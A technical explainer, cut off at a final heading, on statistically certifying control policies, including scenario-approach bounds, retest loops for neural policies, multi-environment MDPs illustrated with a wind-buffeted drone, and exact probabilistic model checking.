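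Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos devised a stricter removal procedure that avoids the factor. The engineers solve the program, remove all the supporting models, solve it again, and repeat. Calafiore shows how his exact law covers this procedure for convex programs whose complexity is always d. With three variables, seven rounds remove 21 models, the same number as before, and ε is 5.4%. The bound is better, but the engineers can no longer choose which models to remove, so the resulting policy may have a higher cost.

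Another option is to leave every model in the program but allow violations. The program minimises its original objective plus a penalty for each violation, and the engineers raise or lower the penalty to trade the objective against risk. According to the survey by Campi and colleagues, the wait-and-judge approach still works if the complexity includes every violated model as well as those needed to reproduce the policy. The engineers don't have to choose the number of violations in advance, but if they try several penalties and keep the policy they like best, they have to divide β among the penalties.

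For procedures that fit none of these patterns, Calafiore offers a much weaker bound from the theory of data compression. With 1,000 models, a set of six that reproduces the policy, no violations and β = 10⁻⁶, this bound on the risk is 90%, compared with 5.4% from the 2018 formula.

### Neural policies

A neural policy may have thousands or millions of weights, and its training is not a convex program. Removing one sampled model from the training set usually changes every weight a little, so reproducing the policy exactly may require the whole sample. The complexity is then N, and the bound is 1.

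Engineers can design the training to avoid this. They start with a large pool of models and an empty training set. They find the model in the pool on which the current policy does worst, add it to the training set, retrain with a fixed random seed, and repeat until the policy passes in the whole pool. Running the same procedure on the final training set alone would add the same models in the same order, so these models reproduce the policy and the 2018 formula applies. With a pool of 10,000 models, a final training set of 50 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 3.3%. The difficulty is that training has to end with a policy that passes in all 10,000 models.

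Using a held-out sample is simpler. The engineers train the policy however they like, freeze it, and check it on fresh models, so the fixed-policy bound applies no matter how many weights the policy has. This is usually best when the models come from a simulator, which can supply as many as the test needs.

Recorded weather is scarcer. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 recorded days and a small convex design problem whose solution has a complexity of 6. Designing on all the days gives a wait-and-judge bound of 3.1%. If they instead design on 500 days and test on the other 500, the policy's risk will be around 1.2%, so it will probably fail on about six test days. The bound is then about 5.3%, so held-out testing wastes data in a case like this.

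A union bound lets the engineers reuse the test models to choose among M candidates. They list the candidates before looking at the test models and replace β with β/M. The bound then holds for all the candidates together, so the engineers can choose among them however they like. Campi and colleagues imagine an evil oracle that recommends a candidate with a false bound whenever there is one. Even if this oracle tells the doctor whether to use the straight or the quadratic band, the doctor ends up with a false bound with probability at most 2 in 1,000.

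Adding candidates to the list requires few extra models because N grows only with the logarithm of M. For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, choosing among 1,000 candidates requires 2,062 models instead of 1,375. But the list can't usefully include every setting of a neural network's weights. A small network with 10,000 32-bit weights has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, which would require about 22 million models for the same ε and β.

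PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of candidates with a measure of how far training has moved the policy. Before seeing the sample, the engineers choose a probability distribution over policies, called the prior. After training they choose another, the posterior, which usually spreads a little around the trained weights. Suppose every policy that the posterior can produce passes in all N models. Then, with confidence 1 − β, the average risk of a policy drawn from the posterior is at most

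1 − exp(−[KL + ln(2√N / β)] / N)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1.8% if KL is 0, 6.6% if it is 50 and 64% if it is 1,000. A similar formula allows for some failures. The engineers can use all their models for training, but the result depends heavily on a good prior. It also applies to a randomised policy on average, and the single network they would like to deploy could be worse.

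### Repair and retest until it passes

Policies often fail when tested on fresh models, and the natural reaction is to retrain on those failures and test again. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) automates this loop. Its program trains a neural policy on a small set of simulated scenarios, then tests it on newly drawn ones. If any test fails, the program adds the failures to the training set and starts another round. It stops at the first policy that passes a complete test.

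Each test uses fresh scenarios, so the fixed-policy bound holds for each round. Confidence in the final policy is lower because every round gives a bad policy another chance to pass, as when engineers extend a sample after a failure. If each test has error probability β, the probability of certifying a bad policy within R rounds can be as high as 1 − (1 − β)ᴿ. With β = 1%, that is 9.6% after 10 rounds and 63% after 100. These worst-case figures assume that retraining never brings the risk below ε. In its correctness proof, *SMC-ES* applies the single-test guarantee to whichever policy finally passes and describes no correction for the number of rounds.

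In practice, the tests may have been long enough to compensate. With ε = β = 1%, a single test needs only 459 scenarios without a failure, and Curcio and colleagues report that their policies passed well over 1,000 in a row. A policy with a risk above 1% would pass 1,000 with a probability of at most about 0.0043%, so even over 200 rounds of such tests, the chance of passing any such policy would stay below 1%. The stated confidence is probably right, although the proof does not establish it.

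A simple correction is to make each round's test stricter than the last. If round r uses an error probability of β/(r(r + 1)), these probabilities add up to at most β however many rounds there are. With ε = β = 1%, the first round needs 528 scenarios, the tenth 926 and the hundredth 1,376.

The bound needs no correction when someone else has already finished the policy. Curcio and colleagues ran their test once on each of 25 published policies for simulated walking robots, and 19 failed. For their own policy, the test supports only the conclusion that a simulated humanoid falls or misses its performance target in at most 1% of starting positions drawn from the same distribution as those tested. This is weaker than their claim that the policy guarantees the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting position.

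*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) applied the same loop to real robots. It trained policies for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. Each scenario consisted of a starting state, drawn uniformly from a chosen region, and a sequence of disturbances. The policy had to reach a minimum performance score and keep the machine within fixed limits for the whole run. The cart, for example, could not move more than 0.35 metres from the centre.

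The team began with a region in which a conventional controller is provably safe according to a simplified linear model. Once a policy passed the test with ε = β = 1%, the program stretched the region along one axis, then retrained and retested the policy. If no policy passed, the program returned to the last policy that had passed and tried another axis. This adds many tests to those in the basic loop, and the study describes no correction for them either.

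The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of the original for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. The cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve, so the average axis grew by only about 57% in both cases. The quadrotor's original region makes up less than half a percent of the enlarged one, so a policy could fail everywhere in the original region and still have a risk below 1% in the enlarged one. That is why it matters that the team also tested the original region separately. Their policies had no failures in either.

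Four policies trained by standard reinforcement learning violated the limits much more often in the enlarged regions, in 7% to 20% of runs on the cart and 15% to 54% on the quadrotor, although their average scores had levelled off during training. They were trained for good average performance, and only the new method trained repeatedly on its own failures.

On the physical machines, the team compared the conventional controller with two of their neural policies, one of them trained with added noise. From three starting positions, the noise-trained policy settled the cart in 58 to 85 control steps, or less than two seconds. The conventional controller took at least 953 steps and the other neural policy at least 699. With a powerful fan blowing on the cart, the noise-trained policy needed at most 86 steps. In the flight cage, the conventional controller failed when the fan was on, while both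 neural policies finished the course. The noise-trained one flew more smoothly and followed its route more closely.

These results come from a handful of runs, and the certificate covers only the simulator in which the policies trained. The team's last experiment shows how little it guarantees elsewhere. They tested the policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the same test at the same 1% levels but only for the small original region. The cart policy trained without noise failed to balance the pole, and neither quadrotor policy completed its route in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region helps indicate whether a policy is ready for real hardware. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from two machines, and the later policies had also had more training.

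*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) adopts the same combination of evolutionary training and repeated statistical tests for very small networks, so a correction for the number of rounds would be useful beyond these two studies.

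## One policy for all models, or a separate policy for each

A model checker normally finds the best policy for the single MDP it is given. If engineers run the checker on every sampled day and count the passes, they learn how often a day allows some safe policy. This is weaker than knowing that one particular policy is safe on most days.

In the per-day guarantee, the policy is chosen after the model is drawn and may depend on it. With probability at least 1 − ε, a new model has a safe policy. In the single-policy guarantee, the engineers fix one policy before the draw, and that policy is safe in the new model with probability at least 1 − ε. The single-policy guarantee implies the per-day one, but the per-day guarantee can hold even when no single policy comes close to meeting the single-policy guarantee.

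### A fork in the valley

Suppose a rock pillar splits the drone's path into a left and a right route. The wind blows from the east on half the days and from the west on the other half. In an east wind, the drone crashes with probability 0.02 on the left route and 0.5 on the right. A west wind swaps the two probabilities. The specification allows a crash probability of up to 0.1.

Every day has a safe route, so a per-day analysis of 200 sampled days finds no failures and gives ε = 5.6% with β = 10⁻⁵. But a drone that has to choose its route without knowing the wind will violate the specification on at least half of all days. If it always goes left, its risk is 50%. If it tosses a coin, its crash probability on the worst day falls from 0.5 to 0.26, but its risk rises to 100% because the crash probability is 0.26 on every day. The coin is therefore better only if the engineer cares about the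 worst day rather than the number of days above the threshold.

Raskin and Sankur (2014) formalised this situation in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. A multiple-environment MDP has one set of states and actions but a finite list of possible transition probabilities. One entry on the list applies throughout, and the controller is not told which. Their motivating example is a treatment guideline for two populations of patients whom doctors can't tell apart. They also show that the best policy may have to randomise, as with the coin.

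It may also need memory, because the controller can sometimes work out which environment it is in. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates this with a deck of three cards, two of them identical. The player draws any number of times and then guesses which card has the duplicate. Each draw shows the duplicated card with probability 2/3. The draws can always mislead, so no strategy wins with certainty, but enough draws bring the probability of winning as close to 1 as desired.

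The drone could do the same by hovering before the fork, if hovering is safe. Suppose each gust blows in the day's main direction with probability 2/3. After nine gusts, the probability that most of them blew against the main direction is 0.145, so the crash probability is 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.145 ≈ 0.09. This single policy is safe every day. Whether one policy can work for all models depends on what the policy can sense and remember as well as on the models.

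Average performance is a poor substitute for either guarantee. If 95% of days had an east wind, a drone that always went left would crash on only 4.4% of flights overall, but on the other 5% of days it would crash half the time. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives this as a reason to look for a policy that performs well in every candidate model. Bordais and Raskin prove that the best worst-case success probability equals the best average one under the least favourable prior, meaning the probabilities for the environments that make this best average lowest. At the fork, without hovering, that prior gives each environment a probability of one half, and the best success probability is 0.74.

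### The drone experiments with a policy for each day

Badings and colleagues' drone guarantees are per-day, since their operator sees the weather first. Their specification requires the drone to reach the target safely with probability at least 0.9. They tested three distributions over the 900 parameters. The first is uniform over the weather conditions in each zone, the second makes a northward push twice as likely as a push in any other direction, and the third does the same for a westward push. In simulated flights, the drone flew directly to the target in the uniform case, close to one of the obstacles in the northward wind, and well clear of that obstacle in the westward wind.

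For each distribution, they sampled 5,000 days and bounded both the share of days with a good enough policy and the share with none. Their text gives the sample size as 1,000, but the narrow gaps between the bounds fit the 5,000 in their table. Each bound below holds with 99.99% confidence.

| Wind | Days with a good enough policy | Days with none |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | at least 90.6% | at least 5.4% |
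| Northward push twice as likely | at least 77.0% | at least 16.8% |
| Westward push twice as likely | at least 76.8% | at least 16.9% |

In an earlier version of the experiment, Cubuktepe and colleagues used a larger model with 2,500 parameters and 266,880 states, and made the favoured direction five times as likely. They reported 0.86, 0.78 and 0.75 from 1,000 samples, using the bound that Badings and colleagues later corrected.

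The right-hand column also applies to single policies. On a day when no policy reaches 0.9, the one the engineers chose in advance doesn't either, so in the uniform wind any policy chosen in advance has a risk of at least 5.4%. The left-hand column doesn't apply to single policies, because at the fork its value would be 100% even though the best policy that cannot sense the wind fails on half of all days.

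A per-day analysis can therefore rule out a single policy but cannot certify one. It is a useful preliminary test that takes little computation. If too many days have no safe policy, searching for a single policy would be a waste, and the engineers need a better drone or a weaker specification.

### Three ways to find a single policy

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, look for one policy that works without knowing the current environment's parameters. They sample N models and choose the policy whose lowest success probability across them, λ, is as high as possible. The risk is the probability that the policy's success probability in a new model falls below λ.

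For a fixed sample, this is a multiple-environment MDP with N environments. Raskin and Sankur proved that deciding whether any policy can reach given success probabilities is NP-hard with only two environments, even if the drone can never return to a state it has left. The best policy for the sample may also need unlimited memory. Rickard and colleagues exclude policies with memory because one with a long memory could fit the sampled days closely and do worse on new ones. They compare three methods, which differ in the kind of policy they use and in how they count the supporting models that determine the bound.

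The simplest method builds an interval MDP, in which each transition probability ranges from its lowest to its highest value in the sample, and finds the best deterministic policy for it. This ignores the dependence between transitions affected by the same wind. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) addresses the same weakness for a single unknown MDP by keeping the shared parameters in the model, and obtains much tighter estimates.

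A sampled model counts as supporting if it supplies an end of at least one interval. With 900 parameters and 200 days, every model is nearly always supporting. If the parameters vary independently, each day's model has a 1% chance of supplying the lowest or highest value of any given parameter, and the chance that at least one of the 200 models supplies no lowest or highest value is about 2%. When every model is supporting, the bound on the risk is 1.

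The next method treats the problem as a game. One player chooses a deterministic policy, an opponent chooses a sampled model, and the first player's payoff is the success probability. At equilibrium, both usually randomise. The first player's strategy is then a mixed policy, meaning that the drone draws a deterministic policy at random before take-off and follows it throughout the flight. The supporting models are those that the opponent chooses with positive probability. At the fork, the drone picks each route half the time and the opponent picks each wind half the time, so one day with each wind is enough to form the supporting set.

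The game is hard to solve because it is so large. The drone model has 7,642 states and six actions, so the number of deterministic policies has nearly 6,000 digits. The method ran out of time on every model except a toy one with four states.

Rickard and colleagues propose subgradient ascent as a practical alternative. It searches over behavioural policies, which draw a new action at random in each state. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions and finds the sampled model in which the policy does worst. It then adjusts the action probabilities in the direction that most improves success in that model, rescales them into valid probabilities, and repeats with smaller and smaller steps. Rickard and colleagues take the supporting models to be the active ones, in which the final policy's success probability equals λ.

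### What the single policy costs

The experiments used N = 200 and β = 10⁻⁵. This table gives the results for the drone in uniform wind. The last column shows the results without access to the day's parameters. For the per-day method, this means computing a policy for one random day and flying it on another.

| Method | Success level λ | Bound on risk | Observed risk | Observed risk, parameters unknown |
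|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each day | 0.301 | 5.6% | 0.3% | 74.9% |
| Single policy, subgradient ascent | 0.195 | 24.5% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Single policy, interval MDP | 0.065 | 100% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

These success levels can't be compared with the 0.9 threshold in the earlier experiments. Rickard and colleagues added a discount factor, which makes a late arrival count for less than an early one, and λ is the result on the worst of 200 days.

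The per-day method looks best when the operator has access to the parameters, but without them it misses its success level on three days out of four. This doesn't contradict the 5.6% bound, which guarantees only that a suitable policy exists. The single policy never uses the parameters, so its two observed figures estimate the same risk and differ only by chance. However, the 74.9% and the 8.9% refer to different success levels, and the table doesn't show how often a policy made for the wrong day would fall below 0.195.

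The single policy responds to the weather to some extent because the state includes the current conditions, but it does not take the day's parameters as input.

Some loss of performance is unavoidable. On a given sample, a single policy's worst-case success probability cannot exceed the level that separate policies reach on the hardest day. It is unclear how much of the drop from 0.301 to 0.195 is unavoidable, because the search may not have found the best policy. In the other two winds, the levels fell from 0.198 to 0.102 and from 0.564 to 0.444. On a benchmark protocol for reaching agreement between computers, a single policy did as well as separate ones, both scoring 0.967.

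The interval method's policy met its own low standard for safety, and its bound of 100% reflects the counting rule rather than the policy's behaviour. The interval method took four minutes to compute, while subgradient ascent took about 24 hours.

### Whether the supporting models were counted correctly

Inverting their formula shows that the 24.5% bound corresponds to 20 active models out of 200. The theorem behind it, by Garatti and Campi, requires the solution to be unique. Rickard and colleagues use a version that also requires non-degeneracy, a condition on the supporting models that the wait-and-judge bound also needs. They assume both conditions hold for behavioural policies but don't prove it.

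Researchers long considered the scenario approach inapplicable to non-convex problems, partly because of degeneracy and the difficulty of finding the true optimum, according to *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019). The drone's problem is non-convex because the probabilities of successive random choices multiply. Suppose the drone must turn left at two consecutive cells to get through a gap. Always turning left succeeds and never turning left fails, so the average success probability of these two policies is 1/2. But turning left half the time at each cell succeeds with probability only 1/4.

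Even in ordinary problems, the optimal policy may not be unique. For example, a drone that always takes the left route never reaches the cells on the right, so changing its actions there gives a different policy with the same success probability. A fixed tie-breaking rule solves this if the optimiser is exact.

Degeneracy can make the count too low or too high. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which describes a software toolbox for scenario problems, gives a repeated constraint as a simple example of degeneracy. Suppose the sample at the fork has 100 identical days of each wind. Removing any single day leaves the coin-tossing policy unchanged, so a search that removes days one at a time finds no supporting models. All 200 days are active, but two are enough to reproduce the policy. Counting active models is therefore too cautious here, and the resulting bound is valid but useless.

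Undercounting is the dangerous error, and it can happen without any repetition. Suppose there are two sampled days and the drone must choose one route for both:

| Route | Success on Monday | Success on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The left route has the better worst case, 0.90, and only Monday is active. But if the engineers removed Tuesday, they would switch to the right route, so both days are needed and counting active days gives 1 instead of 2. If the drone can randomise, it does best by going right about 10% of the time, which gives 0.907 on both days and makes both active. Mixed policies always restore convexity because the success probability of a mixture is a weighted average, but behavioural policies with several successive choices generally don't restore it.

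Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* that inactive constraints can belong to the set that determines the solution of a non-convex problem. The version of the theorem they use no longer needs non-degeneracy, but it still needs the unique optimal solution and a count at least as large as the complexity. Subgradient ascent on a non-convex problem does not guarantee either condition. Rickard and colleagues show that the method came close to the true optimum on a small model, and they leave the analysis of convergence to later work.

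The 24.5% is therefore plausible but unproven. If the policy also depended on 20 inactive days, the same formula would give about 37%. Checking this by removing each day in turn and solving again would take around 200 days of computing at the reported speed. Gallo and colleagues offer a shortcut that also covers suboptimal solutions, but it works only when the uncertainty is added to the constraints independently of the decision. In an MDP, the wind alters the effect of each action, so the shortcut doesn't apply.

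Testing the policy on newly sampled days avoids the problem. If the engineers freeze the policy, draw another 1,000 days and find that it misses its level on 77 of them, the exact binomial upper bound on its probability of missing that level is about 12% at the same β. This is half the published bound, and it holds even if the optimiser found a poor policy.

The interval method avoids the doubtful assumptions by using the non-convex formula that Campi and colleagues published in 2018. A deterministic policy requires that formula because engineers may have to remove several models before a different policy becomes optimal.

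### When a policy for each day is enough

The per-day guarantee is sufficient if the operator knows the parameters before take-off and has time to compute a policy. Time is rarely a problem. Rickard and colleagues solved 200 sampled days in 978 seconds, about five seconds per day. Knowing the parameters is harder. Some of the drone's 900 parameters are probabilities of weather changes during the flight, which the operator can't determine by looking at the sky. A network engineer has an easier task, because sending test packets gives a good estimate of a channel's loss rate.

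An operator who knows the parameters can also run the model checker before flying and cancel the day's deliveries if it finds no policy that meets the specification. The ε in the guarantee then limits how often deliveries are cancelled rather than how often the drone flies in dangerous conditions. In the uniform wind, the operator would cancel on at most 9.4% of days.

Most operators will have only an imperfect forecast. The engineers can treat the entire routine, from reading the forecast to computing and flying the policy, as one fixed policy. They sample days together with their forecasts, compute a policy from each forecast, check it against that day's actual weather, and apply the binomial bound to the number of failures. This gives a single-policy guarantee that accounts for forecast errors. If the forecasts were unrelated to the weather, the test would find the 74.9% failure rate.

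## Exact verification inside each sampled model

Every bound so far requires knowing which sampled models passed and which failed. For a model like the drone's, a probabilistic model checker can determine this by calculation. The engineers draw a day at random, and the checker uses the transition probabilities to compute the policy's crash probability on that day, weighting every possible sequence of gusts by its likelihood. Only the choice of days is random, so β accounts for all the statistical error. Engineers who can only run a simulator have to estimate each crash probability, which adds a second source of error.

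### A day with four states

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow. The checker builds the full list of states and transitions from a short description, simplifies it, and solves a set of equations. To check one policy, the engineers first delete every action that the policy doesn't choose. This leaves a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. This also works for a neural policy if the model has finitely many states, because the engineers can run the network once in each state and record its action.

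Fixing the policy before checking is easy to forget. Without this step, the checker computes the result for whichever policy is best for the property it is given. The tutorial uses a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The policy with the best chance of winning picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77. If that policy is not fixed, the checker reports 0.91, which only a different policy achieves.

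A small chain shows what the equations look like. Suppose the drone is in cell A, in front of a gap. With probability 1 − w it flies through and reaches the target, and with probability w a gust pushes it into cell E, right beside an obstacle. From E, another gust makes it crash with probability w. Otherwise it returns to A and tries again. The chain has four states: A, E, the target and the crash. If a and e are the probabilities of eventually crashing from A and E, then

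a = w e

e = w + (1 − w) a

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = w²/(1 − w + w²). On a day with w = 0.2, the crash probability is 0.04/0.84 ≈ 0.048, so the policy meets the threshold of 0.1. On a day with w = 0.4, it is 0.16/0.76 ≈ 0.21, so the policy fails. The full drone model has about 10,000 states and one such equation for each.

In larger models, the equations can have more than one solution. If the drone hovers in a cell forever, for example, that cell's equation is x = x, which any number satisfies. The true crash probabilities are the smallest solution, so the checker first searches the graph for states that can never lead to a crash and sets their values to 0.

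### When the solver can stop

Solving the equations exactly can be slow because the fractions grow long. Most checkers use value iteration instead. They set every unknown to 0, substitute these values into the right-hand sides to get new ones, and repeat. After i rounds, each value is the probability of crashing within i steps, so the values rise towards the true probability.

Solvers usually stop when the values barely change, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose that at each step the drone crashes with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, reaches the target with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability of eventually crashing is 0.5. But the first round changes the value by only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ stops after that round and reports almost no risk. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that premature stopping also affects practical benchmarks.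 In the orchard game, loosening the precision from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 lowered the reported chance of winning from 0.631 to 0.582.

Values that rise from 0 understate the probability, so stopping early makes dangerous days look safe. If the specification instead sets a minimum probability of success, the same error makes the result cautious. β doesn't cover this error in either case, and drawing more models doesn't help, because the error can occur in all of them.

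Interval iteration fixes this by adding a second calculation that starts at 1 and decreases. For w = 0.2, a is known to lie between 0.04 and 0.072 after three rounds, which is enough to pass the day. For w = 0.4, the lower value reaches 0.16 after two rounds, which is enough to fail it.

Checking an upper bound is even easier than finding one. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a set of guesses is an upper bound if, when the guesses are inserted into the right-hand sides, no result exceeds the corresponding guess. For w = 0.2, take a = 0.05 and e = 0.25. The right-hand sides are 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and neither exceeds its guess. This proves that the crash probability from A is at most 0.05, however the guesses were obtained.

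Floating-point rounding can break such inequalities. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves that the two bounds remain correct if the program always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. Chatterjee and colleagues check their certificates in exact fractions, using a program they formally verified. The checks also helped them find bugs in their own additions to Storm.

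This extra safety can add very little computing time. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs ordinary value iteration first, then guesses an upper bound and tests it. On the orchard game it took 0.018 seconds, against 0.015 for the ordinary method. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026), Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the main algorithms on three sets of benchmarks and recommended value iteration or its optimistic variant as a default. For a safety certificate, the optimistic variant is the better choice.

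### Rare crashes and misleading averages

Calculation has its largest advantage over simulation when crashes are rare. With w = 0.001, the drone in the four-state chain crashes about once in a million flights. A million simulated flights would contain no crash 37% of the time, and estimating the probability to within about 10% would take about 100 million flights for every sampled day. The two equations are no harder to solve than before, but the engineers need a small relative error, because an absolute error of 10⁻⁶ would be as large as the answer. At the drone's threshold of 0.1, the advantage is much smaller, because several hundred simulated flights would usually show whether the crash probability on a day like the one with w = 0.2 is above or below the threshold.

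Simulation can also miss failures that need an unusual combination of circumstances. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car with a path planner, an emergency braking system and a limit on how fast it could steer at low speed. Each worked as intended, but in a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the car could drift off its path and brake, which tightened the steering limit and left it stuck. A model checker finds such a combination, however improbable, if the model contains it.

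A cheaper plan is to simulate one flight on each sampled day, but that measures the average crash probability and not the risk. The two can differ widely:

| Weather | Average crash probability | Risk at threshold 0.1 | Risk at threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% crash probability every day | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Certain crash on one day in 100, none on the others | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With one flight per day, the engineers cannot tell these cases apart, however many days they sample, because each flight independently crashes with probability 1% in both cases. With two flights per day they can, because both flights crash on one day in 10,000 in the first case and on one day in 100 in the second.

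The average loosely limits how often the crash probability can be high. If the average is 1%, the crash probability can exceed 0.1 on at most 10% of days, since otherwise those days alone would push the average above 1%. A company that flies 100 drones a day would still want to know whether that 1% means losing about one drone a day or all 100 at once every hundred days or so.

### What the checks cost

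Badings and colleagues measured how long Storm took to check 1,000 sampled models of each of several standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | States | Seconds per 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity protocol, small | 104,512 | 0.12 |
| Anonymity protocol, large | 8,364,409 | 0.17 |
| Data-transmission protocol | 19,720 | 1.3 |
| Electronic circuit, small | 35,112 | 4.1 |
| Agreement protocol | 22,656 | 27 |
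| Electronic circuit, large | 865,592 | 157 |

Each sample of the large anonymity protocol took 0.17 milliseconds, too little time for any computer to read all of the model's roughly 25 million transitions. Storm presumably solved a much smaller equivalent model. Storm can merge states that behave identically, which removed 95% of the states in the orchard game.

Model size still limits exact verification, because each new component multiplies the number of states. A model with four trees of four fruits each, a raven five steps away and one die already has 22,469 states. Adding a second drone to a model with 10,000 states could produce 100 million states. In *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), 100 samples of a factory model took 47 seconds with 58,400 states and 73 minutes with 2.5 million.

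### Solutions known only as intervals

That study concerns continuous-time Markov chains, which describe systems that can change state at any moment. Each transition has a rate r, and the probability that it fires within time t is 1 − e^(−rt). In the study's epidemic example, the infection and recovery rates are uncertain, and each sampled model has its own pair.

For the largest models, the team kept only the states that the system was reasonably likely to reach. They then solved the reduced model twice, assuming first that every removed state was a target state and then that none was. The true probability lies between the two answers, and keeping more states narrows the interval. For the epidemic model, accepting a relative gap of up to 1% cut the time for 100 samples from 49 minutes to 9. For one fault-tolerant computer system, a single exact solution took 15 minutes, while 100 approximate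 ones took just over three minutes.

When the threshold is fixed in advance, engineers only have to refine the intervals that contain it. If the threshold is 0.1, a model with a crash probability between 0.04 and 0.07 passes, but engineers would have to narrow an interval from 0.08 to 0.12 to tell whether the model passes.

The team had a harder task because they used the sample to set the limits. They drew a band around the sampled results and computed a lower bound on the probability that a new model's result would fall inside it. The bound depends on how many sampled models determine the band, and using intervals instead of exact values can make this number look smaller than it is. In one of their examples, three models determine the band around the intervals, but four determine the band around the exact values. The team therefore counted every model whose interval might help determine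 the band. For a railway crossing with 100 samples, this initially guaranteed only that at least 2.1% of new models would fall inside the band. Narrowing the intervals of the 31 solutions nearest the band's edges raised the figure to 74.7%.

### Continuous motion and neural policies

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to write equations for. Reachability analysis works with sets of states. It starts with the set of all possible starting states, computes a set containing every state the system could reach one step later under any gust up to a stated strength, and repeats this for each later step. To handle a neural policy, it passes the set through the network layer by layer, which gives a range containing every action the network might choose. If no set touches an obstacle in the first T steps, the policy is safe in the sampled model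 for those steps.

Exact sets of reachable states soon become too complicated to store, so the analysis encloses them in simpler shapes such as boxes, which also contain states the system can't reach. Suppose the drone starts between 0 and 1 metre to the right of its path, and at each step the policy moves it halfway back. After one step it is between 0 and 0.5 metres away. A crude analysis that treats the position and the correction as unrelated adds the range [0, 1] to the range [−0.5, 0] and gets [−0.5, 1]. After another step it gets [−1, 1.25]. If there is a wall 1.2 metres to the right of the path, this analysis cannot prove the drone safe, although the drone only moves away from the wall. Better methods keep track of the relationship between position and correction, but they need more computation.

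A barrier certificate proves that a system is safe without following it step by step. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defines one version as a function h that is negative at every unsafe state and at least 0 at every safe one. After any step from a safe state, under any possible disturbance, h must be at least a fixed fraction of its previous value. It therefore never becomes negative, so a system that starts safe stays safe forever.

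For example, suppose the drone must stay within 1 metre of its path, and each step halves its distance x from the path and adds a gust of at most D metres. The engineers try h = 1 − x² as the certificate. If D = 0.3 on a sampled day, a drone that starts within 1 metre is at most 0.8 metres away after one step, so h is at least 0.36, the certificate holds and the day passes. If D = 0.6, a drone at 1 metre can end up 1.1 metres away, so no certificate exists and the day fails. The engineers may look for a different h on each sampled day, even when one policy must serve every day, because h is used only in the proof and not by the drone.

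If gusts have no maximum strength, no policy is safe for certain, and a stochastic barrier bounds the probability of failure instead. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2023) set out the standard conditions in *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design*. The barrier function B is never negative, is at most γ at every starting state and at least 1 at every unsafe state, and its expected value rises by at most c in any step from a safe state. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most γ + cT. With γ = 0.02 and c = 0.0005, the bound for 100 steps is 0.07, so the model passes at a threshold of 0.1. For 200 steps the bound is 0.12, which is above the threshold but does not show that the model fails, since the true probability may be much lower.

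Wu and colleagues point out that barrier methods typically need accurate dynamics and disturbance distributions, which are often unavailable for real systems. A sampled model provides both if the engineers wrote its equations. The barrier conditions must hold at every state, so testing them at a million random states would reintroduce statistical error. Mathiesen and colleagues cover every state by using functions made of flat pieces, which reduces the search for a barrier to a linear program. However, they assume the noise distribution is unknown and draw samples from it, so their certificate has its own probability of being wrong. Engineers who used it inside each sampled model would have to allow for that probability as well as β.

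### Counting the models that nobody could settle

All these methods can end without a verdict. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists running out of computing resources as one of three possible outcomes of a check. A reachability analysis may produce boxes that are too large to settle whether the policy is safe, and a search for a barrier may miss one that exists.

The engineers must count an unsettled model as a failure. Suppose they draw 1,375 models, prove that the policy is safe in 1,300 of them, and run out of time on the other 75. With β = 10⁻⁶, the binomial bound for 75 failures is 8.9%. If they dropped the 75 models, the bound would be 1.1%. That figure is unjustified because the models that are hard to settle may well be the dangerous ones. For example, a policy close to the threshold needs a more precise calculation than one far below it.

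The engineers can go back to the unsettled models, though, with more computing time or a better method. If this proves 70 of the 75 safe, the bound falls to 1.8%. This requires no correction to β, unlike drawing more models after a failure. The number of models without a proof of safety is never smaller than the number of true violations, and the bound rises with that number, so whichever models the engineers revisit, their bound is at least as high as the one they would get from perfect verdicts.

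### Checking whole ranges of parameters

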